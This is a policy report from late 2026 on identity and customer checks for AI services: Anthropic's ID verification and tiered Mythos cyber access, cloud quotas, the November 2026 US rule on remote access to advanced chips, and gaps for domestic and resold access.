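Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a user may see the request when opening "certain capabilities", during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic had not listed the capabilities or said what share of users would face the check.

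The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, but not scans, student cards or digital licences. It also uses Persona, which collects and keeps the images. Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and for how long, and its staff can view them on Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not copy the images or train models on them.

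In June Anthropic added these checks to its privacy policy, effective 8 July. According to CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users*, it may collect data including ID numbers, photographs or videos, and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements of a face. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to consumer accounts. Business and API customers have different terms, but Anthropic can also ask them to verify. An organisation must then give its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying must show ID. This identifies the organisation and one of its staff, but not necessarily the other people using the account.

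On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* attributed the shutdown to Anthropic having no immediate way to verify users. About two and a half weeks later, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the order, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

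Wider use of the April check would not have solved this problem, because many driving licences do not show the holder's nationality and a company's registration number gives no information about its employees. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

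### Vetting organisations for Claude Mythos

Anthropic's strictest checks cover Claude Mythos, a series of models unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave the first version to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and began adding about 150 more in June. It chose them for the importance of their software, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each new organisation also had to meet security requirements.

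The many smaller security teams that wanted access could not get it through this selection. In October Anthropic expanded its *Cyber Verification Program*, which had offered a single level of access to less powerful models, into three tiers that include Mythos.

- Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations that analyse malware, respond to attacks or check for weaknesses. Applicants verify their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic aims to reply in two days.
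- Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work. Up to 75 people can use it.
- Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

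Anthropic asks for much more than identity in the two upper tiers. Like a bank building a customer risk profile, it checks whether the organisation does the work it claims to do. It can compare later use with that claim because members normally have to let it retain their data. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 30 days as the usual retention period for Mythos.

Other requirements cover borrowed and stolen accounts. Members must apply separately before using the programme to serve clients. Anthropic accepts services in which the member's staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished work. It also accepts some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model, but not yet products that let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the most risk,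 while people who receive only a software patch or a security alert have much less opportunity to misuse the model. If members obey these terms, no unknown downstream customer can send prompts to the less restricted model.

Defense Access members must also replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may no longer use long-lived keys. Under the seven-day rule, the French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign on stolen keys would have needed new ones every week. But the rule covers only members of the programme, and ordinary customers' keys are still worth stealing.

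### Checks on cloud platforms

A customer who uses Claude through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft still has to apply to Anthropic for these tiers. The customer creates an Anthropic account, enters the identifier of the cloud account and runs a command to prove that they administer it. They then go through the same verification as other applicants. Anthropic therefore learns the identity of cloud customers who want fewer restrictions, even though the cloud company handles their sign-in.

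Access through Amazon Bedrock is narrower. According to Anthropic, Bedrock does not yet support the human review of flagged activity that the programme normally requires, so only organisations exempt from data retention can use the programme there. OpenAI also offers its Daybreak models on Bedrock. In an article on GPT-5.4-Cyber, Botcrawl reported that OpenAI might limit its more permissive models on outside platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose of a request.

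These arrangements do not cover open-weight models run on rented chips. The large cloud companies have long limited how many advanced chips a new account can rent, and a customer who wants more must request a higher quota, so volume does trigger a check. But quotas exist mainly to ration scarce hardware and avoid unpaid bills, and an approved request does not prove who the customer is. A customer could also stay under the limit by spreading the work over several accounts or providers.

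### What triggers a check

| Check | Trigger | Who can pass it | Published limit on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Certain models, features or programmes | Individuals and businesses | One account or organisation per person |
| Claude ID check | Certain capabilities, integrity checks or compliance | Individuals and businesses | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals for defensive work | Individuals and organisations | None |
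| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals for authorised attacks | Organisations, with rare exceptions | None |
| Claude Defense Access | Fewer refusals for defensive work | Individuals and organisations | No default limit on users |
| Claude Red Team Access | Fewer refusals for authorised attacks | Organisations | 75 people |
| Claude Specialized Access | Testing of critical systems | Organisations | 25 people |

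The limits of 75 and 25 apply to people, and each person could run many instances. Price limits use more effectively. Mythos 5.2 costs at least $40 per million tokens of output. One instance writing 50 tokens a second would cost about $173 a day for output alone, and a thousand would cost about $173,000. Price limits the use of cheaper models much less.

High volume can still lead to a check indirectly, because a sudden jump in requests might make an account look suspicious. Anthropic's "integrity checks" are broad enough to cover that. Neither company has published a usage level at which it will ask for ID.

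An identity check tied to hacking capabilities also misses most fraud and propaganda. The Chinese dating-app studio needed only friendly conversation from Claude, so it had no reason to apply for a restricted tier. Anthropic would have had to notice something suspicious about the account before asking who owned it.

### Privacy and exclusion

Developers objected to OpenAI's check as soon as it appeared. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a 2025 thread on the company's forum, one developer predicted that biometric data would end up for sale when a verification partner went bankrupt or was hacked. ID Tech Wire notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about large stores of identity data at such vendors. Victims of a breach cannot change their faces as they would a password. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, so a single breach there could affect customers of both.

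Anthropic replies that it collects only what it needs, lets Persona use the data only for verification and fraud prevention, and does not share it for marketing. These promises address misuse by the companies more than theft by an outsider. A short, published retention period would reduce the harm from a breach, but Anthropic's help page does not give one. Checking only some users also limits the data at risk, which is a good argument against asking everyone for a passport.

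Selective checks make it hard for users to predict when Anthropic will ask for ID. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that some frustrated users will leave and that Anthropic will have to defend the fairness of its appeals. It calls an ID check reasonable for valuable or risky uses but excessive for simple searches.

Both companies require a physical ID, so people who have only a digital or temporary ID, or no papers at all, cannot pass. OpenAI accepts residence permits, which may help some migrants, but does not offer Daybreak in every region. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user in Saudi Arabia described about ten failed attempts with an identity card and a passport. An applicant in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* passed Persona's check, but OpenAI still refused access and its support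 staff could not explain why. The same applicant had passed Anthropic's check immediately.

These individual complaints do not show how often honest applicants fail, but they fit OpenAI's rules, which prevent support staff from overriding a decision or giving details of the checks behind it. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI also admits a technical error in verifying individual Daybreak Blue members. It removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to reapply.

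People who fail an identity check can generally keep using the ordinary models. That is enough for most users, but an independent security researcher could lose work to a competitor with better tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest models. A rejected applicant to Anthropic's programme can reapply after seven days, though Anthropic can also withdraw access at its discretion.

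### Borrowed identities

A fraudster can forge a document or pay someone else to pass the check. Live selfies make a stolen passport photograph less useful, but they do not stop a willing accomplice, and proxy operators recruit such people. OpenAI's hardware keys add some difficulty, since the accomplice would have to hand over the key or sign in for the buyer. A state-backed group could probably arrange either.

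The checks would work better against small operators with many accounts. The person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news would have needed 29 identities if Anthropic had checked every account and allowed one per person. Even then, the checks would help only if Anthropic linked a banned account to its owner and refused that person a new one. Forrester expects verification to make such tracking easier and more accurate.

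A genuine identity also reveals little about a customer's intent. A certified penetration tester can attack a system without permission, and the dating-app studio might have had valid company papers. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect identification and questions about a customer's work to prevent all misuse, and it uses them alongside its other safeguards.

### Cost and the record of banks

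There is a long record of what such checks cost banks, but what they achieve is less clear. The $56.7 billion estimate that Heim and Egan cited for 2022 covers monitoring and reporting as well as identification, and it does not measure how much crime the work prevented.

US banks' early neglect of their reporting duties suggests that a rule achieves little without enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their own checks, and no examiner comparable to a bank supervisor tests whether those checks work. The companies have a strong commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their models, but less reason to turn away a paying customer who harms third parties.

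A company running a model also has an advantage over a bank, because it can often read the request itself, while a bank normally sees the amount and destination of a payment. If the request looks dangerous, a verified identity and a known line of work help the company decide whether to allow it. The industry panel that doubted the value of identity checks in 2023 was considering rented servers, so its conclusion applies less to hosted models.

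Thorough checks are slow, as the bank survey that i2Coalition cited also found. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand was slowing reviews in late 2026. Anthropic could not examine every Claude user this closely. Even at the Commerce Department's low estimate of $39 per account, checking 100 million people would cost $3.9 billion. Automated selfie checks are probably much cheaper, but they establish only a person's identity.

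Forrester also expects some users to move to companies that do not ask for ID or to run models themselves. A criminal who does this may have to use a weaker model but would escape Anthropic's monitoring.

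## The rule on remote access to advanced chips, November 2026

In January 2009 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A company that needed a licence to ship a chip to China could therefore install the same chip in Malaysia and rent remote access to it to a Chinese customer without a licence.

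The bureau took a similar view of software. If a US company hosted a program on its own server and foreigners used it there without being able to download it, the company had not exported anything. A hosted AI model fits that description well.

### First steps towards a rule

Commerce's policy statement of 13 May 2025 narrowed the gap slightly. It warned chip suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train AI models for companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The warning applied where the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and it relied on existing controls on those uses. Because the statement concerned training, a provider that rented out chips for running a finished model had little reason to think it was covered.

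In January 2026 the Commerce Department attached customer checks to some chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider applications to sell China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. One condition is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The applicant must also give the Bureau a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose ultimate parent company is based in one of them. These conditions apply to both training and inference, but they bind only companies that want such a licence.

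The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the chip controls, so that Commerce could regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over a network as well as shipments of the chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, criticised the bill's definition of cloud services. The definition could determine whether Commerce's new power covered hosted models or only rented chips, which the 2024 draft rule on customer identification had also left unclear. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

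Commerce also had to clarify how its existing controls applied to Chinese companies abroad. Since November 2023 it had required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose parent was based in China, wherever the company operated. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration, which raised doubts about whether the 2023 requirement still applied. Commerce confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy the chips, but could still rent them from someone else.

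### Who needs a licence

Commerce released its rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, as a recent executive order requires. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while Commerce collects comments.

Under the rule, Commerce regulates the supply of chips according to how the data centre will use them. Renting out a chip does not count as an export. A company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, send it from one foreign country to another or transfer it within one if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing, and that the computing is for a company that is based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or has its ultimate parent there. The embargoed countries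 include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Commerce will decide applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, gives the limit as 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. Several data centres count as one if their operator links them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across buildings linked this way.

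The rule also covers changes of use. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit. The owner, operator or anyone else who makes the transfer needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original sale. Putting American chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement.

Data centres that served such customers above the limit before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a data centre that needs new chips every few years.

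Data centres need to know something about their customers to follow these rules. Commerce requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed places. This resembles a bank's search for beneficial owners, but the data centre only has to find out where the customer's ultimate parent is based. In the rule's summary and background, Commerce does not ask data centres to collect passports, watch for fraud or report suspicious customers.

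The rule is less clear about whose computing counts towards the limit. Commerce refers to computing provided to "an entity" in the rule's background section, while Morrison Foerster describes the limit as covering computing for companies in the plural, and advises operators to consider separating these customers' computing from everyone else's. If the limit applies to each company, a data centre could concentrate on its largest customers. If it applies to the combined total, which a cautious operator would assume, a data centre with a hundred small Chinese customers could exceed it and would have to trace the owners of even the smallest.

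### Training or running

Commerce writes in the rule's summary that the restrictions will make it harder for companies from the listed countries to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". In the background section, it describes a level of computing power that customers could use for "training or running" such models, and lists harms that include cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development.

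The broader description fits the licence requirement better. The requirement depends on how much computing the data centre provides and to whom, so it applies equally to a Chinese company renting 1,000 chips to run a chatbot and one renting them to train a new model. The data centre does not have to tell the two apart, which avoids the technical problem of recognising disguised training.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" also suggests that the rule covers more than training. These systems choose which products an online shop displays or which posts appear in a social media feed, and much of their computing happens after training, as they make those choices for users. Commerce exempted them because it did not think they posed the same threat, but it would have had less need to do so if the rule covered only training.

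The exemption brings back the problem of classifying workloads. ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, runs recommender systems and also develops language models. If it told a data centre that it wanted 2,000 chips for recommendations, the data centre would largely have to take the company's word for it. Tests on detecting hidden training would help only partly, since a customer could also disguise one kind of inference as another. Researchers have studied this much less than hidden training, and it would include claiming to run a recommender while running a language model.

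It is also unclear how the rule applies to hosted models. The licence requirement covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and someone sending prompts to a model does use the chips behind it. On a broad reading, a developer that ran its model in a Singapore data centre would have to count the chips serving its Chinese-owned customers. But many users share those chips from one second to the next, and Commerce's background section does not explain how to measure one customer's use. Commerce's earlier position was that using software on someone else's server is not an export, and Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" that position without entirely overturning it.

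The rule also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce has therefore dropped a control based on how much computation was used to train a model and adopted one based on how much computing a foreign customer can use. Commerce never enforced the old control, so it had no practical effect.

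### What 12,000,000 TPP can run

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The limit converts into chips and instances as follows:

1. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by 16 gives roughly 15,800 TPP.
2. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s.
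3. If those chips work at 10 percent of their peak speed, which is plausible for inference, they deliver about 7.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second.
4. An instance of a model like DeepSeek-R1 writing 50 tokens a second needs 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so the chips can run about 20,000 instances at once.

The January rule supports the first step, because it lists the H200, which calculates at the same speed as the H100, among chips below 21,000 TPP. A data centre would reach the limit with around 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which have about 36,000 TPP each. The number of instances would stay roughly the same if the chips ran equally efficiently, but that number depends heavily on the model. For gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI, the same calculation gives about 147,000 instances.

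Unlike a training threshold, this limit does not depend on how long the chips are used. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s all year without the data centre needing a licence under this part of the rule. At the 34 percent utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed for training, the chips would provide about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in that year. The company could train a model like DeepSeek-R1 in a little over five months, but would need about 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a leading model on rented chips, but a much smaller one to training a model like R1.

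It is far above what most criminals would need. The table compares it with the fifty-chip scam discussed above and with real operations, under the same rough assumptions used earlier to estimate their computing.

| Operation | H100s needed | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dating-app studio with 4,700 false identities | 3 | 0.4% |
| Scam division in Myanmar, if a model wrote every message | 6 | 0.8% |
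| A scam run on fifty rented chips | 50 | 7% |
| State-backed espionage campaign of 2025, at its peak | 70 | 9% |
| Distillation campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba | 100 | 13% |

The last figure assumes that each of the 28.8 million exchanges involved about as much text as a request in the espionage campaign. If Claude has ten times as many active parameters as R1, the espionage campaign would have come close to the limit, and the distillation campaign would have exceeded it with about 1,000 chips. These groups used a hosted model, so the comparison shows how many chips they would have had to rent to do the same work themselves.

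Heim and Egan's 2023 estimate implies a price of $5 an hour per H100, so 760 of them would cost about $91,000 a day. A company might pay that to serve millions of users, and an intelligence agency might pay it for a large hacking campaign. A gang defrauding pensioners would not need most of the chips.

The rule also depends on where the customer is based. It does not apply to a customer in France or Nigeria, however many instances that customer runs. Myanmar is among the embargoed countries it covers, but a scam syndicate that rented chips through a company there would use less than a hundredth of the limit. The restrictions on location and size make sense for a rule meant to slow the AI development of rival states, but they mean it does little against ordinary crime.

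Commerce's limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. In 2023, *Deployment Corrections* suggested a similar threshold, 1,000 chips, for checking new customers, but its proposal would have covered customers of any nationality and aimed to find out who they were.

### Data centres inside the United States

The rule almost certainly does not apply to a data centre in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company. Commerce's summary refers to "overseas data centers", although the background section refers to "data centers, wherever located", which could suggest a wider reach.

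The type of transaction answers the question better than either phrase. A supplier needs a licence for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer, under the export regulations, is a change of user or use within a foreign country. Nvidia does none of these when it sells chips to an American company for a data centre in Virginia. "Wherever located" most naturally means that the rule covers every foreign country, including close allies.

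Linked sites might be an exception. If a company connected its Virginia data centre to one in Singapore, Commerce might count the Virginia chips when deciding whether the Singapore site exceeded the limit. The licence would still concern chips going to Singapore.

The result is odd for a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely. A Malaysian data centre now needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company, but the rule does not prevent an American data centre from doing so. One possible justification is that an American provider can monitor a customer's use and cut it off, as Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023. But Commerce has not finished its 2024 draft rule, which would have required the American provider to identify that foreign customer. Neither rule would do much about American customers.

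### Support, objections and enforcement

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years". If the United States has good reason to stop a Chinese company from buying 10,000 chips, letting the company rent them in Malaysia defeats much of the purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) likewise describes Commerce's aim as bringing protections for remote use into line with those for shipments.

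Unusually, the announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although Commerce issued it. Shortly before publication, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. Much of the attention then was on Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Megaspeed was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

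Commerce put the rule into effect without first asking for comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, and that Commerce relied on its powers under the 2018 export law. Data centres had only days between seeing the rule's text and having to follow it. By contrast, Commerce took three years to draft the customer identification rule and has left it unfinished for almost three more. Johnson describes the new rule as covering data centres in embargoed countries, but coverage depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data centre is. This error in the trade press suggests that smaller operators may also struggle to understand the rule.

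The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of existing data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access, and advises operators to consider their enforcement risk. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could fairly complain if Commerce now treated its earlier contracts as violations.

A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Commerce considers chips sent to these countries more likely to be diverted elsewhere. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company with a site in Malaysia still has to consider how much computing it sells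 to Chinese customers.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises Commerce for not publishing its evidence against each country. It also asks whether better enforcement of the old rules would have achieved as much, and how Commerce will measure success. These are reasonable questions, though Commerce may have intelligence it cannot publish. Singapore's ministries responded cautiously, saying they were consulting affected companies and did "not condone" the use of ties to Singapore to evade other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

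Enforcement depends heavily on the data centre, which has a commercial interest in keeping the customers it must investigate. A Chinese company can rent through a reseller or a newly registered firm with a local director, and the data centre may fail to find the parent despite an honest effort. The licence duty applies only to a supplier with "knowledge", but as in the 2024 draft, this includes awareness of a high probability. Commerce also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to watch data centres that American inspectors would find hard to visit.

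Splitting the work among cloud companies is probably the easiest way round the limit for inference. The provision on linked data centres is most useful against training, because inference can run in buildings that aren't connected to each other. A customer who only runs a model could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies. Those 3,500 chips could run more than 90,000 instances like those in the calculation above. Nothing in Commerce's description of linked sites suggests that it would add these rentals together, and each company would see only a customer below the limit.

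Commerce will accept public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the limit and the method of adding up linked sites as important subjects for them. Commerce could lower the limit in response, but it would have to cut the limit by more than 90% to cover even the fifty-chip scam. Data centres would then have to trace the owners of many small businesses.

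## Domestic and resold access under the rules in force, December 2026

The rules that apply to a cloud customer in December 2026 depend mostly on where the chips are, who owns the customer and how much computing it rents, and much less on what it does with a model. Four invented customers illustrate this.

### Four customers

The first customer is a Chinese-owned firm that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Egan estimate that such a run needs at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days, about 63 times the limit in Commerce's November rule on remote access. The data centre and its chip supplier must find out where the firm's ultimate parent is based, and whoever supplies the chips or transfers them to this use needs a licence. Commerce would presumably learn the customer's identity from the application. US export regulations generally require the parties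 to such transactions to keep records for five years. No US rule requires the firm to report the training run itself, but the firm must notify the European Commission if it intends to offer the model in the EU.

Suppose the same firm trains nothing and only runs 10,000 instances of a model like DeepSeek-R1 in that data centre. If the chips run at 10 percent of peak speed, the firm needs about 375 H100s, half the limit. If the data centre has no other Chinese-owned customers, it needs no licence to serve this one, and nobody has to tell a government about the firm. The data centre still has to check the firm's ownership to know how close it is to the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security says a foreign company involved in evading the rule could be put on the Entity List and lose its supply of American chips.

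If the firm wanted to buy those chips instead of renting them, it would need a licence for even one.

The third customer is a shell company registered in Delaware, with valid papers and no real business. It rents 200 H100s from an American cloud company to run an open-weight model. The chips could run about 5,300 instances of R1, or 39,000 of the smaller gpt-oss-120b, and would cost about $24,000 a day at the $5 per chip-hour implied by Heim and Egan's 2023 estimate. No federal rule in force requires the cloud company to verify the customer's identity or ask who owns it. Sanctions law gives the cloud company a reason to check names against the Treasury's lists, but a false name would pass. The shell company's bank does have to identify the company and its main owners, so it may have a better record of the customer than the cloud company does. But the bank would see only a payment for computing,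 not what the chips were used for.

The last customer sends prompts to a leading American model through a reseller's account. The model's developer may have checked the reseller under its own policy. No US law requires either company to identify the person typing the prompts.

| Customer | Who must establish identity | Who must keep the record | Who must tell a government | Voluntary checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
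| Chinese-owned firm training in Malaysia | Data centre and chip supplier, for ownership | Parties to the licensed transaction | Licence applicant, and the firm itself if it will offer the model in the EU | The data centre's own |
| Same firm running 10,000 instances there | Data centre, for ownership | Data centre, in practice, to prove it checked | Nobody, if the data centre stays below the limit | The data centre's own |
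| Delaware shell company renting 200 chips | Its bank, for the bank account | Its bank | Its bank, if the payments look suspicious | Quota reviews and billing checks |
| Person using a reseller's account | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The developer may check the reseller |

Police can still get whatever records exist with a subpoena or warrant. A bank that became suspicious of the shell company would have to file a report, but a cloud company could not simply send its records to the government. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) explains that companies are "generally prohibited" from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. The Stored Communications Act imposes this restriction, with exceptions that include emergencies threatening someone's life.

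Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to let cloud companies report suspected misuse to Commerce. Gottheimer's office called the reports voluntary, but Moolenaar, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), said the bill would "require" companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities. The rest of both announcements supports Gottheimer's description. The bill covers customers associated with US adversaries, so it would help with the shell company only if the provider suspected such a connection. The bill does not appear to have become law.

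### Why Americans fall outside the rules

US presidents based the cloud orders of 2021 and 2023 on existing emergency powers over foreign threats, and the chip rules on existing export law. Neither gives Commerce an obvious way to make an American cloud company identify an American customer.

Congress could write a law that covers domestic customers too. The bank identification rule already applies to both Americans and foreigners, and California's SB 1047 would have done the same for customers of large clusters had it not been vetoed. The domestic gap therefore comes mostly from which laws the government chose to use and what it was worried about.

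The worry was Chinese access to computing on a very large scale. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that Chinese customers could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent. The shell company's 200 chips are 0.03 percent of that number. Ignoring the shell company is reasonable if the goal is to slow Chinese AI development, but it is a serious omission if the goal is to stop fraud or automated hacking, because most known operations needed fewer than 200 chips.

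The main bills in Congress also focus on foreigners. The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act covers customers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and only when they rent infrastructure. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms, on which the cloud company runs more of the software, and proposes wording that covers services used to "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. "Operate" would bring in inference. The House version is broader still and appears to include ready-made software, so it could give Commerce clear authority over access to hosted models. Under any of these versions, the law would not cover an American using the same service.

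IAPS also explains how uncertain the existing authority is. In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners off two Claude models, relying on controls meant for military-intelligence users. Its letter restricted sending the models out of the United States, but left unclear whether that included letting a foreigner type prompts into a website. Anthropic shut off access anyway. The restriction depended on nationality, so it gave Anthropic no reason to learn anything else about its American users.

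A draft bill from January 2026, U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would apply to any use of rented infrastructure, including inference run on it, although its title is about foreign entities using American data centres to train AI models. Providers would verify their foreign customers, but the bill has no provision for verifying Americans. Providers would send the verification to the intelligence agencies and the US cybersecurity agency if a customer had ties to certain foreign entities. Commerce would ban foreign customers it found to be using the service for hacking, and would study whether providers could screen out such customers in advance.

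Rules that apply to foreign customers also encourage them to pass as American. Jeff Watkins, a technology executive at the consultancy XDesign, said in ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* that the 2024 proposal might lead to US-based "umbrella companies" renting computing on behalf of Chinese users. The proposal's check on beneficial owners would have caught such a company only if the company named its owners truthfully.

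A foreign company that can build in the United States has an even simpler route. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a Chinese cloud company's data centre on American soil can buy controlled chips because nobody exports them. Introl is a data-centre services company, not a legal authority, but its reading is consistent with Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), which says the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers covers destinations outside the United States.

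### The owner behind the shell company

A Delaware certificate of incorporation does not name a company's owners. Congress tried to fill this gap nationwide with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's FinCEN. In March 2025 an interim rule exempted companies formed in the United States, and FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The final rule took effect on 14 August, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026).

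Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. Someone in Hong Kong who registers a Hong Kong company to do business in Delaware may have to give FinCEN their name, but they can form a new Delaware company without reporting anything.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the exemption, saying it gives relief to millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. On 27 October, attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia asked a federal court in Oregon to strike down the rule, arguing that FinCEN had exempted nearly all the companies Congress meant to cover, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). They also want to stop FinCEN from deleting the information that Americans have already filed, which they say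 investigators use in fraud cases. It was unclear whether FinCEN had begun deleting it. The exemption remains in force while the case continues.

The exemption has a limited effect on identifying cloud customers, because the 2021 law opened the register only to government agencies, police and, with the customer's consent, banks. A cloud company could not have used it to find out who owned the Delaware shell. Police could have used it to look for a person's name after tracing a scam to the rented chips. They must now rely on the bank's records, the cloud company's billing details, or the firm that filed the incorporation papers. If the states win, police could regain access to the register, though a criminal might have filed a false name there too.

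### What the law asks of resellers

Resellers of physical chips have fairly clear duties. Holland & Knight (2026) advise exporters and resellers to investigate the corporate structure and headquarters of customers and end users, because a sale to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence. Resellers of computing time have fewer duties, and resellers of access to a hosted model have almost none.

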